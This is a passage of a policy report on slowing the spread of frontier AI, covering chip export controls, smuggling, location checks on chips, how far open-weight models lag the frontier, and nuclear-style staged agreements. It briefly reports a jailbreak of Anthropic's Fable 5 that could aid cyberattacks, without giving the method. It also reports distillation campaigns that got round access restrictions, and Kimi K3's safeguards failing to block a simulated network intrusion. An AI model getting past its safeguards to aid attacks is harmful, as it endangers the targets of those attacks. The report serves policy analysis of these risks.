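Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that shutting American companies out of China would only help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". He also pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

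Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related products to China. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is at most 80,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said, without explaining why, that the company had stopped shipping the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

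Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but the main obstacle was Beijing, which restricted imports because it wants its companies to use Chinese chips. Reuters reported, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and that some 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia's reported sales are far too low to include 600,000 chips at close to the usual price, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the number is too high. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University also thinks China had largely refused delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

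If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong could complete 18 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in three months. A policy that would let them into China is hard to reconcile with one that requires a licence when a Chinese company rents the 758th H100 in Malaysia. One defence is that Washington can choose the buyers of licensed chips and collect a tariff. But chips in China are much harder to inspect or switch off than chips in Malaysia, so a government worried mainly about training would have reason to prefer the rentals.

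| How a Chinese company can get computing power | American position after 19 November 2026 | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s | Case-by-case licences | China can refuse the chips, and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buy newer Nvidia chips | Barred | Smuggling |
| Rent chips in a third country | Supplier or operator needs a licence above 12,000,000 TPP | Small rentals from many unconnected operators; tenants who hide their owners |
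| Rent chips in the United States | Outside the text of the new rule | No limit under this rule |
| Have its own design made abroad | Licence needed unless the designer has approved status | Front companies |
| Buy Chinese-made chips | No direct control, only limits on chipmaking machines | Chinese factories improve |

### Smuggling

Analysts estimate how many chips are smuggled from court cases, press reports, resellers' advertisements and evidence of what Chinese companies are running, then guess how much they have missed, so their ranges are wide. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. MIRI's range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s covers a longer period. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion to be "relatively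 small and insignificant". That view is harder to defend now, because even 140,000 H100s could do four runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

The largest alleged case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. Reports allege that many of them ended up with Chinese companies, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports. NewsBreak's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO Amid China Spy Scandal*, a brief unsigned item, gives a figure of 240,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would have cost about $7 billion, which fits the reported spending but does not show where the chips went. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of blocking efforts over several months to put the company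 on a trade blacklist.

Prosecutors have proved much smaller amounts. In December 2025, on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, about 4 per cent of the think tank's middle estimate for a single year. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

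The charge in Singapore was fraud because American export rules are not Singapore's law. Since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has obliged every state to control exports of materials for nuclear weapons. No such resolution covers chips, so American officials depend on threats or on the goodwill of the countries that the chips pass through. The November rule provides for import restrictions and blacklisting where a country tolerates evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

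Model weights can provide a new kind of evidence about which chips a developer used. In November 2026 researchers reported that leading Chinese open-weight models contain numerical patterns suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* compares the patterns to fingerprints. The method needs no access to a data centre, but it works only on models whose weights are public, and a developer who knows about it may be able to hide the traces. It also does not show whether the chips were smuggled into Shanghai or rented in Malaysia, where the training may have been lawful.

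### Where is the chip?

A chip could also help to prove its own location. In the best-developed design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that returns within 2 milliseconds therefore comes from a chip no more than 200 kilometres away, however clever its owner. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore but is actually in China, some 2,000 kilometres away or more, cannot answer in less than about 20 milliseconds. (Belfield describes the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China as "a few microseconds", but it would be tens of thousands of them.)

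A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow or missing reply is weak evidence that it has moved, because the network may be congested or the owner may have unplugged the chip. The authority would have to treat repeated failures to reply as a violation, and it would need trusted servers within a few hundred kilometres of every large buyer. Owners could also try to extract the chip's key and use it to answer from another device. The check can tolerate some errors and still catch diverted shipments, because thousands of chips would fail at once if a cluster went missing.

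The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require sellers to build location checks into controlled chips within about six months of its enactment. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed software that lets customers monitor their chips and can estimate where the chips are, partly from how long they take to reply. Customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers will not, so the software does little against diversion unless a government makes it compulsory.

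Buyers may object to location checks in chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation and argued against putting remote off-switches in chips. Even a perfect location check would not stop new entrants from renting access to chips, since the chips would be exactly where their owners had said.

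### China's own chips

The controls would matter much less if Chinese factories could match TSMC. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip on sale then, the Ascend 910C, had about four fifths of the peak speed of an H100, which Nvidia had released three years earlier. That would make Huawei's output equal to about 160,000 H100s, a little over 1 per cent of the AI computing power the world added in 2025. Some private analysts thought Huawei could make several times as many chips, partly from components that TSMC had produced for an intermediary before anyone noticed, but even four times as many would have been only about 5 per cent.

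Kessler's estimate is more than a year old, and he warned against taking comfort from it because China was investing heavily to catch up. China's main handicap is machinery. ASML does not sell its most advanced lithography machines there, so Chinese factories have to make fine patterns with older equipment in more steps, which costs more and ruins more chips.

Huang's argument that controls speed up China's chip development is serious. Chinese companies used to prefer Nvidia, whose software their engineers knew, so Huawei had trouble finding customers. The controls gave Huawei those customers, along with their money and bug reports, and gave Beijing a reason to pay for the factories. Similarly, India learned to build its own reactors after most suppliers cut it off following its 1974 nuclear test.

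But India's reactors were small and took a long time, so the example supports the other side too. Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests that the controls hurt. They rented chips abroad, allegedly bought smuggled ones and took what H200s they could get, which they would hardly have done if Huawei's chips had been as good and as plentiful. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Lau and Huang, who says the opposite, both have an interest in what they claim.

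Huang's case is weaker still because Beijing kept out most H200 chips to protect domestic producers after Washington allowed their sale. If China reserves its market for Huawei anyway, American controls protect Huawei less than Huang claimed. The controls may still be what convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, and lifting them would not undo that.

The controls probably reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers now and bring forward the day when China no longer needs foreign chips. Whether that is a good trade depends on how governments use the time before then.

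### Chips in return for safeguards

Controls of this kind only deny access to chips, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered its members civilian nuclear technology. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would similarly offer its members chips. An International AI Agency would set rules for large training runs and check members' compliance. Countries that make chips and their components would then sell large numbers of state-of-the-art chips only to states the agency found compliant. A state that failed could regain access once it had corrected its violations.

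The proposal has four stages. First, makers would give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identity and report each sale to a registry, which could begin with only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Second, each holder would become responsible for transferring its chips properly, and auditors would make random visits. Random visits would probably be enough, because nobody can train a frontier model on a few missing chips. Third, chips would need built-in features such as location checks, limits on how fast they can exchange data, or a certificate that the owner has to renew. Fourth, suppliers would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement.

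Belfield's agreement would in one way be a better bargain for buyers than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-nuclear states that joined the treaty had to renounce the weapon, while countries that joined the agreement could still train frontier models under supervision. Suppliers would have to follow the same safeguards at home. Belfield still expects complaints of a new divide between haves and have-nots. He thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips and had no effective rules for frontier AI when he wrote, are likely to resent it.

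Recent events suggest that countries with no other source of chips would accept many conditions to get them. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which is roughly the first stage of Belfield's plan, although nobody had promised Malaysia anything in return. The November rule also contains the beginnings of an exchange. When BIS decides on licences for Malaysia and the other four countries, it will consider how well each one controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). The exception for preapproved companies in the Emirates suggests another form for the bargain, in which suppliers vet individual companies rather than whole countries.

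These buyers would want to know that the chips will keep coming, and the American record on this is poor. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government published a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, opened sales to China, and then imposed licence requirements on five countries while claiming that some past rentals had been illegal all along. The nuclear bargain has lasted partly because it is a treaty, which a supplier cannot rewrite by publishing a notice. Under an interim rule, a government that admits inspectors in return for chips could find the terms changed a year later.

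China is the hardest buyer to persuade. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely at first, though he notes that his agreement would at least give Beijing a way to regain access. The H200 was a small test of that offer. Sales were conditional on customer screening and American testing, and China let in very few of the chips. Perhaps chips two generations old were not worth the dependence but newer ones would be. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), Trump suggested after meeting President Xi on 19 November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, but those will also be old by then.

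China also has supplies to withhold. It had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics, and its suspension of that ban was due to expire at the end of November 2026, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported. This lets China bargain over the terms of any agreement in a way that Malaysia cannot. If Huawei's chips become good enough to export, China could also sell them to countries that dislike the inspections, like a nuclear seller outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

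## Capabilities that spread as software

Chip controls are most effective against an entrant that has to train a frontier model from scratch. Other entrants can spend less by downloading a model whose developer has published the weights, distilling a better model through its answers, or waiting until research makes the training affordable. None of these routes requires stealing weights. How long chip controls delay an entrant therefore depends on how quickly capabilities arrive by these other routes.

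### Open release

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to lead a popular ranking for front-end coding (building what users see on a website), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July.

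At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 is a 2.8-terabyte file that fits in the memory of 35 H100s. In practice, running it takes five standard servers with 40 chips in total, which cost about $5,400 a day at $5.60 per chip per hour. A small company could afford that, but most hobbyists could not.

Open models also have many users. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. One user may download a file many times, so there are fewer holders than downloads, but nobody has a list of the holders.

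Most users choose open models for ordinary reasons. They can run a model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Safety researchers also need access to weights for some experiments. A government that restricted open release would take these benefits from many people to deny the model to a few.

### How far behind open models are

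A capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears and when followers acquire it. For open models, the lag is roughly how long governments have before anyone can run what only a few companies could run at first.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best models with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag, the time between the two dates, averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

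The result depends on the meaning of "significantly better". Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That beat the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, but not the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, although the margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely.

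Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the real frontier may be ahead of the one outsiders can measure.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous skill, breaking into computers. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first test gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

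The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders, so success does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded network.

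AISI had found a lag of six to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its measure, while it has widened slightly on Epoch's. The two measures cover different skills and periods, so both may be right. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. The open models also cost less to run, with an attempt at the network attack costing about $85 with the closed models AISI tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

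| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, index of many benchmarks | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI (US government), overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
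| CAISI, overall ability | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |

The last two rows come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as reported by the National Law Review. CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI measured the lag to GLM-5.2's release in June, while CAISI's "about six months" better fits the date of its own evaluation in July. Some of the difference between the lags therefore comes from the choice of end date.

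An average lag can also hide sudden jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI warns that its results are not a forecast. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind. When AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, it scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models scored 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

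Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block any of this work. A criminal who can run the model all day does not need it to succeed every time, so a test of average performance may make an open model look safer than it is.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment and usage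 patterns, and reports from other companies that had seen similar activity. That month OpenAI told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to distill its Gemini models, according to Just Security.

In September Anthropic widened the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, puts that campaign at 151 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

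The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes how the Moonshot campaign allegedly worked. When a customer typed a question into Moonshot's Kimi chatbot, Moonshot secretly passed it to Claude and presented Claude's answer as its own. It kept the question, the answer and Claude's reasoning as training material. It relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot would have gained real questions, which are better for training than invented ones, but it would also have sent its customers' data to an American company. Anthropic reported seeing material from a Chinese police case-management system.

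Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 accounts, averaging about 46 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily produce that many, so Anthropic could hardly have caught these accounts by counting messages. Tighter limits on every account would also have restricted paying customers.

Distillation on this scale does not replace the rest of training. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 words, they would total 151 billion words, a small share of the trillions that a developer uses in the first phase of training. Distillation saves the copier only part of the later work, in which developers teach a model to reason, write programs and use tools, and the copier still needs chips for the rest of training. Chip controls and limits on distillation therefore work better together than either does alone.

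Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3 and of using Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China. The Decoder sees some support for the distillation claim in Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general skills and programming but little about attacks. This explanation fits the evidence, but Kimi K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot put little effort into that skill.

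The dates also limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, went offline three days later and returned on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That left fewer than three weeks of public access, at most enough to collect material for the last stage of training. Moonshot's alleged traffic went mostly to older Opus models, but Anthropic (2026) says one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

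The counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also acknowledges that distillation is widely used and legitimate, since developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries to train its models. That weakens its moral complaint but does not affect whether the campaigns took place. For a government trying to slow proliferation, the ethics of copying matter less than whether anyone can stop it. Anthropic's figures for Moonshot rose sevenfold after it first exposed the company.

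### Catching up by research

An entrant that neither downloads nor distils a model can wait until training takes less compute. How long it has to wait depends on algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold fall each year for their draft treaty. Newer estimates put it at about sixfold, with a wide range, and estimates for followers catching up run from 16-fold to 60-fold.

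The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The threefold estimate is based on how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted ordinary text. It captures improvements in the first phase of training but misses most of what developers have since gained by training models to reason and use tools, which makes models much more useful but not much better at predicting text. Estimates based on benchmark scores include those gains and so are higher. The range is wide partly because few developers disclose how much compute they use.

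The catch-up estimates compare the first model to reach a given score with the most economical model that reaches it later. The first developer often spends more than necessary because it does not know what will work. The follower knows that the goal is possible, can read published research and may distil the leader's model. Some followers also tune their models to the tests, which makes their progress look faster than it is.

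According to Epoch's data, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it scored 142.0 on Epoch's index. Three months later, DeepSeek released an update of its R1 model that scored 142.2 with about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth as much. An eightfold reduction every three months would compound to several thousandfold in a year, a rate nobody proposes. Part of the gap must reflect differences between the two companies that existed all along, so a single pair of models is weak evidence of the yearly rate.

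For chip controls, the catch-up rate is the more relevant one, since a follower does not have to repeat the leader's mistakes. Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. At the November rule's limit of about 758 H100s in one foreign data centre, a Chinese company could do about a forty-third of that in three months. If the requirement falls a-fold each year, the company has to wait

t = ln 43 / ln a years.

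| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute to match today's 10^26 model after one year | Wait until 758 H100s can match it in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 41 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 16 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 months |

The same threshold could thus delay a follower by more than three years or by less than one. Even the shortest delay in the table is longer than the four-to-eight-month lag of open models, so for most entrants, downloading an open model will remain faster than doing the research.

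### The American control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered model weights as well as chips. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule excluded open-weight models and closed models below the threshold, as the law firm King & Spalding explained at the time.

The exclusion followed from American export law, which generally does not control technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. There was also a practical reason. Gradient Flow's *Navigating Washington’s New Frontier on AI Controls* suggests that limits on closed weights become much less useful once similar open models exist. Under this approach, the control protected a closed model's lead only until an open model matched it, which by Epoch's estimate took about four months.

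The rule of November 2026 ended this unenforced control and removed a companion provision that covered certain weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight. Companies therefore no longer need a licence under that control to export closed weights. In practice the control applied to few companies, because the leading American developers sell access to their models and keep the weights.

### Switching off a hosted model

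On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare called this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, though the unenforced 2025 rule had also covered models.

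The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. Anthropic replied that the same trick worked on models that had been on sale for months (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). If Anthropic is right, switching off the two newest models did little against this danger.

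The department relented in steps. In a second letter on 26 June, it allowed a list of American companies and agencies, along with their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. The government never published any of this in the Federal Register, where American rules normally appear.

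The legal basis was uncertain. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export." But a customer who sends Claude a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because of the burden on American business.

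The Harvard Law Review sets out arguments for and against treating access to a model as equivalent to receiving its technology. The government could argue that distillation lets a determined user extract much of a model's ability through questions. But the export regulations do not count "theoretical or potential access" as a release, and they exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run and people cannot read, from the definition of a deemed export. Weights resemble object code in that respect, so Commerce would probably have had the weaker case in court.

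One letter on a Friday evening made the two models unavailable worldwide, which no government could do to a stock of uranium. The letter worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights. The next day Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised that companies in any country could run it on their own hardware. Z.ai had presumably planned the release before the letter, but the letter gave it a good selling point. President Macron of France warned at a summit that month that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight.

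### China's draft controls

China's leaders have had reasons to like open models, which help Chinese companies win users and trust abroad. On 17 July, the day after the release of Kimi K3, President Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, but three months later his government proposed to restrict it.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of export controls. Of these, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to ChinaTalk (2026). For large AI models, the draft covers the weights as well as unpublished source code, model designs and training methods. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three conditions:

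- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it is among the world's ten best, on any of several measures that include overall performance, safety and how much people use it.

The first condition matches the 2025 American threshold and the one in California's law, but it would not cover any models yet. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model had passed that threshold by October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second condition would cover four models, including Kimi K3. It suits Chinese developers' methods better, because many of them build very large models that use only a fraction of their weights for each question, which keeps training compute low. A developer could still avoid it by keeping a model just under two trillion weights. The third condition is so vague that officials could apply it to almost any successful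 model.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, so it would not restrict Kimi K3's published weights. This gives developers a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final. In the meantime, exporters have to register any transfer of the listed technologies. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. If so, a company that publishes a model's weights could have to register the release as an export, even though it has no specific recipient.

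Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of open models without yet doing so. The text seems to support her reading. ChinaTalk reads the model controls as mainly protecting intellectual property rather than preventing proliferation, but the effect on entrants could be the same. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a Chinese licence requirement for open release would probably lengthen the lag more than any rule Washington could write.

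### Where control is still possible

Export controls are designed for transfers from an exporter to a recipient across a border. People can download published weights from a website, perhaps in a third country, and the original developer may never know. Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The most important chokepoint is the decision to publish. A government could require tests before release, or a delay until defenders have had time to use the closed version. Either measure works only if the developer is subject to that government's laws.

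After a model is published, governments can still order websites to remove it, forbid companies to offer it as a service, or make cloud providers check who rents the chips to run it. Like the old American controls on encryption, these measures would mostly affect people who obey the law. They would have little effect on a criminal group with its own copy, though chip rules would still limit the scale of its use.

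Developers can defend against distillation mainly at the level of customer accounts. They can verify customers' identities, hide the model's reasoning and share information about fraudulent accounts. These steps make copying harder, but none can prevent it while the company sells answers to the public. The answers may also contain restricted information. Just Security notes that models can probably already produce technical information whose export the law restricts, under rules written for single transfers between known parties. Licensing the weights would not prevent that.

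Critics argue, including in another Just Security article, that export controls can gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once capabilities spread through open releases. Gaining time may be enough for governments that want to prepare for a dangerous capability, since they do not need to lead permanently. A delay of even six months would roughly double the warning that the current lag gives them.

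### The free-speech objection

Americans who publish weights could argue that a licence requirement violates the US First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before someone may speak. The argument depends first on whether weights are speech, which Ben Vagle considers unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026).

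The closest precedents concern encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It held that source code was speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court reached a similar view of source code in 2000. Weights are a harder case because nobody reads them to learn the developer's ideas. Supporters of treating weights as protected speech can answer that researchers do study them, and that scientists publish them as part of sharing results.

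In 1979 the U.S. government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article on national security grounds. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The episode suggests that a court might block publication if the danger were grave enough, but that the block may not last.

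Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whatever courts eventually decide. American film censorship law offers a model. A 1965 Supreme Court decision required censors to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove there that the ban was justified. A similar system for weights could set a deadline for safety tests and require the government to defend a refusal before a judge. The June letter to Anthropic had none of these features, but a court might have treated it differently because it restricted the use of a service rather than the publication of a file.

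Such protections would slow the government down, and a release cannot be reversed if the judge later sides with the government. A short automatic delay while the court decides would solve much of this problem. The greater limit is that a US system would apply mainly to American developers, whose open models are mostly not the strongest. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai would not be bound by an American licence, nor is the Chinese government bound by the First Amendment.

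## Taking the tracks in stages, with verification

Governments are unlikely to accept chip limits, guarded weights and export rules all at once, because none would trust the others to carry them out. Negotiators usually deal with distrust by dividing an agreement into stages. Each stage has an entry condition that must be met before the parties begin it, a check that shows each party whether the others have kept their promises, and a way back, which sets out what a party may do and what it can recover if a check fails or somebody leaves. START I, for example, gave each side three years to come down to 9,150 warheads, five to reach 7,950 and seven to reach 6,000. Inspectors counted along the way, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice.

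A track, by contrast, is a line of effort that can proceed at the same time as others. The United States paid to guard Russian uranium in the same years that both countries were destroying missiles. One stage can include steps from several tracks. For example, a country might agree to secure its laboratories in return for chips.

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A company that has promised stronger security at that level must provide it as soon as a model reaches the threshold, whatever anyone else does. A stage, by contrast, begins only when the parties agree to it. They could make a threshold the entry condition, for example by agreeing that inspections begin once a model can break into a well-guarded network. But a model may reach that threshold within months, and governments would need much longer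 to hire inspectors and negotiate access for them.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

The earliest attempt at nuclear control failed partly over the order of the steps. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and license and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

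Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would set up controls afterwards, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Each proposed order of steps protected the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, inspectors would have mapped Soviet industry while the United States kept its bombs, and Washington would have had a large say in deciding when the system worked well enough to give them up. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, its one great advantage, and then relied on the word of a closed country. In December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which made the vote worthless. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

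A better sequence might not have saved the talks. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and his spies had already sent him much of the American design. Still, neither side proposed steps small enough that it would have been safe if the other had stopped halfway.

A similar dispute could arise over AI. If the United States asked for inspections first, China would have to open its data centres while American export controls stayed in place. If China asked for chips first, the United States would give up part of its lead in return for inspections later.

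### The dated steps of the Iran deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) split the exchange into smaller stages. Its central measure was Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The deal's limits aimed to lengthen this from two or three months to at least a year, so that the other governments would have time to respond.

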